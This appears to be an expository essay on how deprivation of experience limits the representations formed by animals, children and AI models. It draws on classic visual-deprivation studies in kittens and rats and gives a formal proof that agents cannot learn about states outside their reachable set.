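# How Restricted Physical and Social Experience Limits What Animals, Children and Machines Can Learn to Represent

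## How an environment can limit what a learner represents

Animals, children and artificial neural networks form many of their internal representations of the world from experience. If something is missing from their environment, the corresponding representation may be absent, develop late or take an unusual form. Neuroscientists have studied this for decades, mostly by controlling what young animals see. Psychologists have studied children deprived of sight, language or care. Machine-learning researchers can run similar experiments on neural networks by choosing their training data.

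In *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023) raised rats for two to three months in opaque plastic spheres, which had no corners or straight walls. After some days in a square box, the rats' brains mapped it much as other rats' brains do. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, a network that learns to predict text, only on English from 1700 to 1913. The model predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less well than descriptions of earlier ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rats eventually got experience of the square box but the model was never trained on later text.

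The environment is everything outside a learner, including other agents, that determines what it can observe and what its actions do. Experience is the sequence of observations and consequences the learner receives, which is usually much less than the environment offers. Deprivation is the removal of one kind of experience during development, by experiment or by circumstance. Controlled rearing is stricter because the experimenter raises an animal from birth or hatching and fixes the contents of its surroundings.

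An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on a result. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some objective, such as predicting the next word. The training data are the examples that drive these adjustments, and a network trained only on text has no other experience. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its data as it acts. It observes a situation, takes an action, receives a new observation and a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Its choices therefore shape its experience, but no exploration strategy can take it outside its reachable set, which contains every situation that some sequence of its available actions has a chance of leading to. In self-play, an agent's only partners or opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself.

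Researchers disagree about how much restricted experience ultimately matters. Networks with different designs and training data often come to resemble one another, and the human brain, in how they group things. Some theorists infer that all sufficiently capable systems converge on one best model of reality, which would suggest that a gap in experience only delays a learner. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that a system's surroundings, senses, possible actions and goals determine which regularities it picks up, so two systems agree where these constraints overlap and differ systematically elsewhere. They expect that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not represent the world as a person does. Bees and people differ in many ways besides experience, so deprivation studies can test its effect more directly by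 changing experience within one species.

### What a representation is, and three ways to measure one

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties an internal state may have: it carries information about the world, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format the rest of the system can read, and the system uses it. Much machine-learning work requires only the first of these before calling a state a representation. A deprived learner calls for a stricter sense, in which a representation is an internal state of a brain or network that carries information about something and is used in behaviour or computation. A state can carry information that the rest of the system cannot readily use. The retina's output, for example, already contains the information needed to tell one object from another, but the brain has to rework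 it heavily before any simple readout could do so.

The most direct measurement records a single neuron, or a single unit of a network, while the experimenter varies the input. What comes out is selectivity, the degree to which a neuron, brain region or unit responds more to one kind of input than to others. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, put related ideas into exact form. Let *s* be the feature of interest and *r* the response. *H* is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits, and *I(s;r)* is how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Then:

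sensitivity = *I(s;r)* / *H(s)*  
specificity = *I(s;r)* / *H(r)*

Suppose *s* is whether an edge is straight or curved, with each equally likely, so *H(s)* is 1 bit. A neuron has four equally common firing rates, two of which occur only with straight edges and two only with curved ones. Its firing rate always identifies the edge's shape, so sensitivity is 1. But *H(r)* is 2 bits, so specificity is only 1/2, and half of the neuron's variation is unrelated to shape. If that half depends on the edge's brightness, the neuron also lacks invariance, the third measure, because its response to a given shape changes with a feature other than shape.

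In a cage with only curved edges, *H(s)* is zero, and no neuron can carry information about the difference between straight and curved. To test whether a deprived animal could represent straightness, the experimenter must show it a straight edge, which begins to supply the missing experience. The animal's responses to the first exposures are therefore better evidence of the effects of deprivation than any later responses.

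Decoding algorithms try to recover a feature from the combined activity of many neurons, usually with a weighted sum, on the reasoning that a later stage of the brain could compute something similar. *Decoding the Brain* uses the name "decoder's dictum" for the inference that if information can be decoded from neural activity, the brain represents it, and calls for careful scrutiny of that inference. Successful decoding shows that the information is available, but not that the brain uses it. Decoding may also fail only because the instrument is too coarse. As Baker and colleagues point out, brain scans can miss a signal that is too local or too brief. Showing that the brain uses the information requires intervening on the neurons. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys pushed the animals' reports of motion towards the direction those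 neurons respond to most strongly.

Behaviour is often the only evidence of what a child represents. Responses to new inputs are the strongest behavioural evidence, because a learner can handle familiar inputs from memory. For example, a chick that recognises an object from an angle it has never seen has stored more than the views it received. But Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, notes that behaviour tends to understate the effect of early experience on any one circuit, because it comes at the end of a long chain of circuits. A learner can therefore behave normally even if one of its circuits is abnormal.

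### Four kinds of restriction

**The input is absent.** This is the simplest case. *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics*, another study of sphere-reared rats, lists what the sphere lacks: straight borders and the straight paths along them, flat surfaces, and right-angled corners. But the sphere does have unbroken curvature, so a rat reared in one has learned a different geometry rather than none.

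**The input is present but the learner's actions do not affect it.** In a 1952 experiment that Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987) review in *Experience and Brain Development*, rats lived in small cages inside a larger enclosure full of objects, which they could see but not interact with. This experience improved their performance in later maze tests only a little. Rats that can move freely in such enclosures generally do better than cage-reared rats on complex tasks, so the benefit evidently does not come from seeing the enclosure.

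**The input arrives late.** A child who has cataracts removed at age five, or who leaves an institution for an adoptive family at age two, then gets the same kind of experience as other children, only later.

**No partner responds to the learner.** A deaf child may grow up among people who do not sign. A game-playing agent in self-play gets responses, but only from a player that plays as it does. Greenough and colleagues suggest that infants produce part of their own expected experience, because a baby's smiles and noises may shape how adults speak to it. A baby with no one to answer it misses the speech it would have prompted as well as the speech it would have overheard.

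Outside the laboratory, these restrictions occur together. An infant in an understaffed orphanage has few toys, sees few people and has little effect on either, so it is hard to tell afterwards which restriction caused the harm.

### Four outcomes

Some representations never form, at least in the time that anyone has tested. For example, according to Knudsen, the ability to see depth by combining the two eyes' images requires early experience of the eyes working together.

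Others form late, as the sphere-raised rats' position-coding cells did.

Restricted early experience can also change whether a learner uses a representation by default, without removing the ability to use it. Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, gave people two taps in quick succession, one on each hand, and asked which side came first. Sighted people do worse with their hands crossed, because they automatically place a touch in visual space, where the right hand now lies on the left. Crossing the hands does not impair people blind from birth. It also did not impair people who were born with dense cataracts and had them removed between the ages of two months and 21 years, as long as the session contained only touches. When the experimenters mixed in sounds, crossing the hands markedly impaired participants with the same history.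 These people could link touch to visual space but did not do so by default. Researchers who ran only the first experiment would have concluded that the ability was missing. The groups were small, with twelve people in the touch-only experiment and fourteen in the mixed one, including seven who took part in both.

Finally, some representations form even when experience is restricted. In Harvard MCB's *Innate or Earned?*, Dániel Barabási describes zebrafish larvae that developed under anaesthesia without any brain activity. After the drug washed out, their visually guided behaviour was near normal. He and his co-authors conclude that genes specify most of the circuitry an animal needs for daily life, and that later plasticity mainly keeps it stable.

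That conclusion may not generalize far. Fish do much of their visual processing in the retina and the midbrain, close to the sense organ, and Knudsen counts circuits near the sensory periphery among those most likely to form without experience. In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, a review of the mammalian visual cortex, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) find that even within this one area, responses to the eye on the opposite side of the head develop largely on their own, while responses to the eye on the same side need patterned vision. They argue that vision supplies combinations of features that the cortex cannot construct unaided, and a fish's ability to follow a moving pattern is consistent with that.

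### Timing, bias and what experience does

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which a given experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it has later. Knudsen describes how a juvenile barn owl with altered hearing or vision acquires a distorted map of where sounds come from, but can still acquire a normal map as an adult if its normal senses and a rich environment are restored. A critical period is a sensitive period whose effects are permanent, as when a duckling imprints on whatever it followed in its first days. These periods tend to end earlier for circuits that process basic features than for circuits that process complex objects, so the same late experience may restore one ability but not another. Age alone is a poor guide to when a period ends, because deprivation can prolong it. Gorzek and Trachtenberg doubt that critical periods open at all. They argue that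 cortical learning runs continuously from before the eyes open, and that critical periods have a real end but no real beginning.

An inductive bias is anything other than the evidence it has received that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others. In an example from *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a learner told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid may guess that "3,4 -> 5" is too, if it is biased towards the number line, or "3,4 -> 3", if it is biased towards strings that share characters with the first. Every learner needs some such bias, because a generalisation that only repeats the training examples cannot predict anything else, an argument that *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces to a 1980 paper by Mitchell. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that deduction alone does not establish any relation between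 data a learner has seen and data it has not. When a deprived learner copes with something it never met, some evolved or designed bias has therefore allowed it to generalise from the experience it did have.

Experience can be instructive, meaning that it determines what the learner represents, or permissive, meaning that it only allows a predetermined development to proceed. When experimenters opened young ferrets' eyes early and showed them a scrambled, unnatural pattern of motion for six hours, the ferrets became more selective for that pattern, so the experience was instructive. Most ferrets that had already had at least a day of natural sight became more selective for ordinary smooth motion after watching the same sort of pattern, so for them the experience was permissive. Deprivation alone cannot distinguish the two, because removing either kind of experience causes the same deficit.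 Experimenters have to substitute an unusual experience and test whether the brain comes to represent it.

Greenough and colleagues thought "sensitive period" was a useful label that explained little, and proposed dividing development instead by the kind of information an animal stores. Experience-expectant development relies on things that every member of a species can expect to encounter, such as borders between light and dark. The brain produces more synapses, the connections between neurons, in advance than it can keep, and sensory activity then determines which survive. Experience-dependent development stores information particular to an individual, such as where food is or the words of a language. Here the brain appears to grow new synapses in response to events, and it can do so for much or all of life. Rats kept in cages full of changing objects had 20 to 25 per cent more synapses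 per neuron in the upper visual cortex than rats kept alone in bare cages.

Under this scheme, an animal that misses an expected experience may permanently lose connections through pruning, whereas one that misses an individual experience can still learn later. The scheme does not treat the two processes as wholly independent. Language involves both, because every human infant can expect to hear or see a language, but not a particular one such as Finnish.

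### What a deprivation study needs

An experiment that withholds an input must exclude it completely, which is harder than it may seem. The Norwegian team cleaned the rats' spheres in total darkness, wearing night-vision goggles. Unwanted text is harder to keep out than light. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a Chinese model on books composed before 1840. The first corpus, dated by a common rule of thumb, effectively stopped at 1644 yet contained twentieth-century material. After Liu re-dated and cleaned the corpus, an audit still found post-1840 text. None of Liu's tests on the model had exposed it, so a model's apparent ignorance is poor evidence that its corpus is clean.

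Other controls differ from the deprived group in one respect. Rats in opaque cubes led the same dull life as rats in opaque spheres, except that their enclosures had corners. Badde and colleagues tested people whose cataracts had developed during childhood. Like the deprived group, these people had lived with clouded lenses and had surgery, but they had seen as infants, and crossing their hands impaired them in both experiments. Greenough and colleagues' review describes a control within the same animal. Experimenters severed the link between the two halves of rats' brains, covered one eye with an opaque contact lens and trained the rats in mazes. Neurons in the visual cortex opposite the open eye grew more branches than those on the other side. Stress and hormones reach both halves alike, so they could not have produced the difference.

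Checking a learner's basic functions helps rule out simpler explanations for a failed test. Rearing in the dark can damage the retina in some species and disrupt hormones, feeding and maternal care, while sewing the eyelids shut can lengthen the eyeball and make the animal short-sighted. An animal that fails a visual test after such treatment may have blurred vision. Visually deprived rats do as well as others on comparably complex tasks that use other senses, which at least rules out a general learning impairment. A language model might likewise fail because it is weak at everything. Luo and colleagues partly address this possibility by comparing the model's surprisal for events before and after the cutoff.

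Then the experimenter has to supply the missing experience and test again. Without this step, nobody can tell whether a representation will never form or has not formed yet, and Badde and colleagues treat it as a condition for claiming a sensitive period. Depriving another group in the same way during adulthood shows whether the timing mattered or whether long confinement at any age would have had the same effect. The step is easy with networks, because the experimenter can train a second model with the missing material put back. Liu did this with a series of smaller models, measuring the ratio of each model's surprise at events after 1840 to its surprise at events up to 1820, with a modern model as reference. Adding later court records to the training data cut the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' results began to diverge at the 1820s, where the added records start.

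## Why acting cannot supply what the environment lacks

Liu could give a model the court records it had missed because Liu controlled the training data. A learner that chooses its own actions can fill such gaps itself by exploring, but only within its reachable set. A short proof shows that nothing outside that set affects what it learns.

### The proof

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, the probability *p₀(s)* of starting in state *s*, and the transition probability *T(s′ | s, a)* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Learners rarely see the whole state, so the argument also uses the probability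 *O(o | s)* that state *s* produces observation *o*. Any reward can be treated as part of the observation.

The reachable set *R* contains every possible starting state and every state that some sequence of actions might reach from a starting state. A policy *π* gives the probability of each next action, given all the observations and actions so far. It can be random, use a perfect memory of that history or favor novelty.

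Now take two worlds with the same actions and the same starting probabilities. Suppose *T* and *O* are identical in both worlds for every state in *R* and every action, but the worlds may differ in any way outside *R*. Then every policy produces the same distribution of histories in both worlds.

The proof is by induction over time steps. At step 0, a history consists of a state and an observation, with probability *p₀(s₀) × O(o₀ | s₀)*. The worlds share *p₀*, and every possible starting state is in *R*, so they share *O* there too. Next, suppose that the worlds agree on the probability of every history up to step *t*. Adding one more step multiplies that probability by

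*π(aₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ)* × *T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)* × *O(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)*

The *π* term is the same in both worlds because the same learner has seen the same things. If the history so far is possible, *sₜ* is in *R*, so the *T* term is also the same. If *T* is zero, the longer history is impossible in both worlds. If *T* is above zero, *sₜ₊₁* is also in *R*, so the *O* term is the same. The history therefore has the same probability in both worlds at step *t* + 1 and, by induction, at every step. The learner does not see the states, but summing over them gives the same distribution of what it does see in both worlds.

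A learner's representations depend on its starting design, its history and perhaps some internal randomness. None of these depends on which of the two worlds it is in, so its representations cannot either. The same goes for its beliefs. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × *P*(history | world 1) / *P*(history | world 2)

and the fraction is 1 for every history that can occur.

### A locked door

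An agent is in a room with a door that none of its actions can open. Behind the door is either a garden or a staircase, and the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the garden. No sound, draught or light in the room depends on which it is. At each step the agent chooses at random between pushing the door and knocking on it, and nothing happens. Any particular record of a million steps has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ whether the door hides a garden or a staircase, so the odds are still 9 to 1 at the end. A cleverer agent would produce different records, but each would still be equally probable in both cases, so the odds would not change.

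*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for one class of partly observed environments. An agent that stays long enough in one part of the environment can become almost certain which of the remaining possibilities is true, but only if what it can observe there differs between them. Otherwise, staying brings no information, and the agent's best strategy is to find the best way out.

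Even a very small difference is enough to reveal what is behind the door. Suppose the door creaks with probability 0.50 at each step if there is a garden behind it and 0.51 if there is a staircase. After a million steps, the record of creaks would almost certainly favour the truth by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰. A faint leak can likewise add up over months of rearing, so the researchers who cleaned the rats' spheres in total darkness were right to be so careful.

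If no policy has more than a probability *ε* of getting through the door in the time available, the probability of any event in the agent's history differs between the two worlds by at most *ε*. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) considers ignoring hard-to-reach states because they cannot add much reward to any policy. An agent that learns only from reward would therefore gain little by representing them.

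### Experience that is available but hard to find

Learners also miss many experiences that are available to them. Suppose the locked door is replaced with one that opens after 20 correct left-or-right choices. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so an agent choosing at random opens the door about once in 1,048,576 attempts. A million steps allow only 50,000 attempts, so the agent has roughly a 5 per cent chance of seeing the other side. If it fails, its record looks much like that of the agent at the door that never opens. An observer would have to know how the door works to tell whether the agent could have opened it.

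Better exploration helps with this door. An agent that never repeats a failed sequence needs about half as many attempts on average. If the lock clicks after each correct choice and resets after a wrong one, an agent that remembers the clicks needs 11 attempts on average and never more than 21.

The evidence an agent lacks may come from an untried action in a familiar place, so going to new places is not always the right way to explore. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) compares two ways of scoring an agent's options in four test environments. One scores each option by whether it leads to new states, and the other by how much information it should yield. In two environments, including a T-shaped maze, the agent's usual behaviour already visited every state, so the new-state score was the same for every option and gave no guidance. In all four environments,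 expected information was zero for the usual behaviour and positive for every alternative.

An agent's senses can also limit what it learns. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) distinguishes reachability, which ensures that random exploration covers every possible observation, from identifiability, which ensures that the observations can reveal the hidden state. For example, an agent that cannot detect ultraviolet light could spend years beside an ultraviolet lamp without learning whether the lamp is on.

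There are also cases where persistence may succeed but is not guaranteed to, even with unlimited time. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) studies agents that do not know about all of their own actions and have to discover them. In some of its cases, there is a fixed probability that no algorithm ever discovers the action that matters. This can happen when each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. For example, if search number *t* succeeds with probability 1/(*t* + 1)², the chance that an endless series of searches never succeeds is one half.

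### Which tasks force an agent to learn a model

An agent can often succeed without learning everything it could learn from its reachable set. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind identify ranges of tasks wide enough that an agent must learn all of it to succeed across them.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. They considered decisions, such as diagnoses, that do not themselves alter the environment. The changes were local interventions, which set or transform a variable without regard to the others, and random mixtures of these. They proved that, for almost all such tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment, an agent that decides optimally under all these changes must have learned the causal model of everything that influences its score.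 This model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can predict the effect of intervening on one of them. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

Their proof recovers the model by finding where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease, and an onlooker wants to learn the disease rate *p* from its guesses. The onlooker tells the agent that some outside cause will give the disease to a randomly chosen fraction *q* of patients. If the agent switches from guessing "healthy" to guessing "ill" at *q* = 0.375, the two must be equally likely at that point, so 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2. More complex mixtures of interventions reveal the links between variables in the same way.

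A narrow range of conditions can leave causal links undetermined. Suppose an agent learns only from a table showing how often a disease and a symptom occur together. The table is consistent with the disease causing the symptom or the symptom causing the disease, and the agent can diagnose equally well in either case. If a hospital then starts suppressing the symptom, the disease rate stays the same if the disease causes the symptom, but falls if the symptom causes the disease. Until somebody intervenes, the agent cannot tell which causes which, unless it can make some further assumption about how causes work. Richens and Everitt expect that agents able to cope with a smaller set of changes still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

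Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned from changes in the surroundings to changes in the goal. Their agent sees the whole state of its world and receives goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. By offering the agent a series of either-or goals and noting which option it pursues, an onlooker can estimate any transition probability *P* with an error of at most

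√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned in detail how its actions change the world, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. With *P* = 0.01 and goals of 101 steps, the error can reach 0.015, more than *P* itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that transition.

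The guarantee disappears if the agent must achieve every goal with its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for all such goals without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also tested agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

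The theorem is consistent with the argument about the locked door, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Applied only to the room, it implies that a sufficiently capable agent has learned how the room works, but nothing about the other side of the door. The theorem also does not show that the agent has a representation in the strict sense, which requires the agent to use what it has learned. As Richens and colleagues point out, their proof shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

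Pursuing new goals also requires less knowledge than coping with changed surroundings. If two features of a world always change together, an agent can plan just as well without knowing whether one causes the other. It needs to know this only if something might interfere with one of them.

### What the proof allows

An agent can be right about the garden without evidence. If its odds of 9 to 1 match how often such doors lead to gardens, it will be right about nine such doors in ten. The proof assumes that the same learner enters both worlds, but natural selection shaped animals' genomes in the actual world, where their ancestors may have had the experience that the individual lacks. This presumably explains why the anaesthetised zebrafish larvae had near-normal vision. Engineers can also build a useful bias into a network, and Richens and Everitt note that such biases may be enough for good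 decisions in many real tasks. But a bias does not adjust to the individual case, so an agent that expects a garden will be just as confident when the door leads to a staircase.

Learners can also combine things they already know. An agent that has seen gardens elsewhere can represent one behind this door, and it may be able to predict combinations it has never met. Suppose objects come in ten shapes and ten colours. If an object's value is the sum of one number for its shape and another for its colour, a learner that assumes this rule can work out all 100 values from 19 well-chosen objects. But if shape and colour can interact in any way, those 19 values don't determine the other 81, and the learner cannot tell from the 19 whether shape and colour interact.

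Some agents change their surroundings, for instance by making a key. The reachable set already includes the results of such actions, so a locked room that contains the materials for a key is not completely closed to an agent that can use them. Children gain a similar freedom as they grow older and choose more of their surroundings.

Other agents can also supply information. If someone who is right 95 per cent of the time tells the agent that there is a staircase behind the door, the odds on the garden fall from 9:1 to 9:19, a probability of about 0.32. This is consistent with the proof, because the informant is part of the environment and tends to say different things in the two worlds. Text and records of other agents' actions can carry information in the same way, as long as the learner can interpret them.

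### Deducing and observing

Deduction, by contrast, needs no information about which world the learner is in. The agent can work out mathematical truths because they are the same in both worlds, but it cannot work out what is behind the door, because that differs between the worlds while its experience is the same in both. Bayes' rule does not describe learning by deduction, because it applies to a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Real learners do not, and they can form new representations by thinking about old experience.

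An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a good example. The conjecture, by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, concerns large systems of equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b*, where only remainders after division by some large fixed number count. It states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy just 1 per cent. A fast general method for finding such values would therefore also give fast methods for a vast range of other problems whose solutions are easy to check.

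OpenAI published its model's proof on October 6, 2026, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Aaronson (2026) reports in the blog post *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 open problems. It solved about a tenth of them, using roughly three hours of heavy computation for each one solved. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found that the proof relies on a completely new code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy to expose errors. Aaronson (2026) writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that earlier attempts got stuck using two older codes, and that the new code avoids their limitations.

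*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes how the new construction allows the proof to use an existing theorem unchanged. The model could have learned that theorem from its training data, but it had to invent the code, which it did without making any new measurement of the physical world. The proof was therefore more like the door with the 20-choice lock than the one that never opens, because it was very hard to find but followed from mathematics already available.

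Deduction alone cannot establish which physical laws our universe follows. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes another OpenAI proof from October 2026, which establishes that the theory is mathematically sound without relying on approximations. The proof would be just as valid in a universe with different physical laws. Physicists already had good reason to think the theory describes this universe, because its predictions match their measurements extremely accurately.

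## Kittens with restricted vision and networks trained first on degraded images

The order in which evidence arrives affects what brains and most artificial networks learn. A kitten that spends its first three months with one eye closed remains nearly blind in that eye after more than a year of looking through it. An ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule would end up with the same beliefs whether it received a clue early or late, because two clues multiply the odds by the same amount whichever comes first.

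### Closing one eye

*The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981), a Nobel lecture, describes experiments that Wiesel and David Hubel began in the early 1960s. They already knew that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond best to a line or edge at a particular angle, and that many respond to both eyes. To find out how much of this depends on experience, they sewed the lids of one eye shut in kittens and left the other eye open for comparison. A closed lid lets through about a third of the light but no shapes. This was enough to deprive the cortical cells, which respond to contours and hardly at all to changes in overall brightness.

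When the experimenters opened the eye three months later, the kittens could not see with it. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cortical cell at a time and rated each on a seven-point scale, from cells that respond only to the eye on the opposite side to cells that respond only to the eye on the same side. Cells in the middle respond equally to both eyes. Normal animals have cells all along the scale, but in the deprived kittens most cells responded only to the eye that had stayed open.

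Later work on monkeys found that cells in the relay station between the eye and the cortex had shrunk but still responded briskly to the eye that had been shut, so the fault lay in their connections to the cortex. Fibres from the two eyes normally end in the cortex in alternating bands, each about half a millimetre wide. After months of closure, the closed eye's bands had narrowed to thin strips and the open eye's bands had widened to fill the space. Most cortical cells that had lost their input from the closed eye therefore still responded, but to the open eye.

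Wiesel and Hubel, in *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens*, followed seven kittens for three to 18 months after opening an eye that had been kept closed. The first signs of sight in that eye appeared after two or three weeks, and improvement more or less stopped after three or four months. With its good eye covered, one kitten bumped into chair legs and slid down from a chair, feeling its way with its forepaws. The kitten promptly jumped to the floor when the good eye was uncovered. In four kittens, the experimenters sewed the good eye shut when they opened the deprived one, to force the animal to use the deprived eye, but this did not help. In one of these kittens, 45 of 54 cells still responded only to the eye that had been open first, although that eye had been shut for three months.

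The effect of closing one eye depends on the animal's age. A monkey's cortex is most sensitive in the first six weeks of life, when closing one eye from day 8 to day 20 has about the same effect on cortical cells as closing it for months. One monkey had an eye closed for only nine days, from day 21 to day 30, and then lived with both eyes open for four years. It slowly regained the use of the eye, but with about half the sharpness of the other, and most of its cortical cells still did not respond to that eye. A long closure at one year has a moderate effect, and 18 months of closure in a six-year-old monkey had no detectable effect. A cat's critical period lasts three to four months.

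The damage is reversible within that period. When Hubel and Wiesel switched which eye was closed in a three-week-old monkey, nearly all the cells came to respond to the eye that had been closed first. The same switch at one year had no effect, although closing an eye for the first time at that age still does some harm. According to Wiesel, connections that have already changed once seem harder to repair.

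### Why closing both eyes does less harm

When one eye of a kitten is kept closed, it evidently loses most of its connections to cortical cells because the open eye takes them over, rather than through disuse. If disuse were the cause, closing both eyes should leave the cells unresponsive to either. Wiesel and Hubel found that in kittens with both eyes shut for three months, 73 per cent of cells still responded and 41 per cent responded normally.

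The anatomist Ray Guillery tested this by damaging a small patch of retina in the open eye of kittens whose other eye was shut. The closed eye's relay cells shrank as usual, except in the part of the relay station that served the damaged patch, where they had no competition from the open eye and grew to normal size. Wiesel also describes monkeys that had one eye muscle cut, so that the eyes pointed in different directions. Both eyes still received normal visual input, but their images no longer matched. Three out of four monkeys saw sharply with each eye but could not fuse the two images, and almost none of their cortical cells responded to both eyes.

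Wiesel suggested that a connection survives if it is active when the receiving cell fires. The two eyes normally send matching signals, so the weaker eye's connection is active even when the stronger eye makes the cell fire. A closed or misaligned eye is active at other times, so it loses its connections.

Competition between the eyes doesn't explain all of the damage, because kittens with both eyes closed were still virtually blind. More than a quarter of their cortical cells did not respond at all, and about a third responded abnormally. In the one kitten that then had an eye opened for 14 months, 10 per cent of cells were unresponsive but 60 per cent were abnormal, mostly in their responses to the opened eye. Some connections had apparently re-formed incorrectly.

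### Kittens reared among stripes

Closing an eye changes which eye a cell responds to. It is harder to tell whether experience can also change what the cell responds to. In a normal cat, different cells prefer different angles, and together they cover all of them. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) describes an experiment in which Hirsch and Spinelli reared kittens with one eye viewing vertical stripes and the other horizontal ones. Of the 21 cells they found that responded to elongated shapes, all responded to only one eye, and 20 preferred an angle close to the one that eye had seen.

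Blakemore and Cooper kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped cylinder, with vertical stripes for one kitten and horizontal for the other. The total exposure was almost 300 hours, according to Blakemore and Mitchell's *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning*. Afterwards, neither kitten had any cells tuned to lines at right angles to its stripes, and each ignored a rod held at that angle.

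Stryker and Sherk (1975), in *Modification of cortical orientation selectivity in the cat by restricted visual experience*, tried to replicate the cylinder result and failed. Such experiments are easy to get wrong because cells that prefer the same angle sit together in columns, so an electrode that runs down one column records the same preference repeatedly. An experimenter who knows which stripes the kitten saw may also lean towards the expected answer when a cell's preference is unclear.

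Stryker and colleagues addressed both problems in 1978, in *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex of effectively restricting early visual experience*. They limited the early visual experience of nine cats to horizontal or vertical lines inside opaque goggles. They then sampled cells at regular intervals along slanting tracks and used a computer to measure the preferred angles. The experimenters did not know during the recordings what each cat had seen. They found a weaker bias towards the experienced angles than the 1970 papers had reported. In 1999 Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer avoided the sampling problem by imaging the surface of the cortex. In cats reared among stripes, up to twice as much of this surface was devoted to the experienced angle as to the perpendicular one, but large areas still responded to angles the cats had never seen.

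A bias of this kind can arise in two ways. Imagine a kitten that sees only vertical stripes and starts with 100 cells, half preferring vertical lines and half horizontal. If experience only preserves selectivity, 40 of the horizontal cells might lose theirs, leaving 50 vertical cells and 10 horizontal ones. If experience creates selectivity, 33 horizontal cells might become vertical, giving 83 vertical cells and 17 horizontal ones. About 83 per cent of the selective cells prefer vertical in both cases, so that percentage doesn't show which explanation is right. The number of selective cells does differ, at 60 in the first case and 100 in the second. The 1978 results looked more like loss, whereas Sengpiel and colleagues concluded that some cells had changed their preference. In this example, only 17 of the 50 horizontal cells would have to switch to produce a two-to-one ratio.

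Experience certainly doesn't create all of the selectivity. Newborn monkeys that have never seen a contour already have cells with preferred angles. Wiesel also describes a monkey that saw only vertical stripes, through one eye, for 57 hours over six weeks. Its cells still covered every angle, but their connections to the eyes had changed. Cells that preferred vertical lines responded mainly to the open eye, as if only the other eye had been deprived. Those that preferred horizontal lines tended to respond to one eye or the other but not both, as cells do after both eyes have been kept closed.

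### Six hours of scrambled motion

The ferret experiment that separated instructive from permissive experience tested the same question for motion. A striped pattern that steps through eight positions in order appears to drift smoothly. The researchers also shuffled the steps, for example into the order 8, 3, 6, 2, 7, 4, 1, 5, which does not resemble drift in either direction. The ferrets saw these patterns under anaesthetic.

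The two groups' results overlapped. All four ferrets whose eyes the researchers had opened early became more selective for the shuffled pattern, but one of them also became more selective for the direction of ordinary motion. Of the eight that already had one to ten days of natural sight, seven became more selective for ordinary direction and six gained no selectivity for the shuffled pattern. The best predictor of which effect a ferret would show was how sharply its cells were tuned to angle at the start, a sign of how mature the cortex is.

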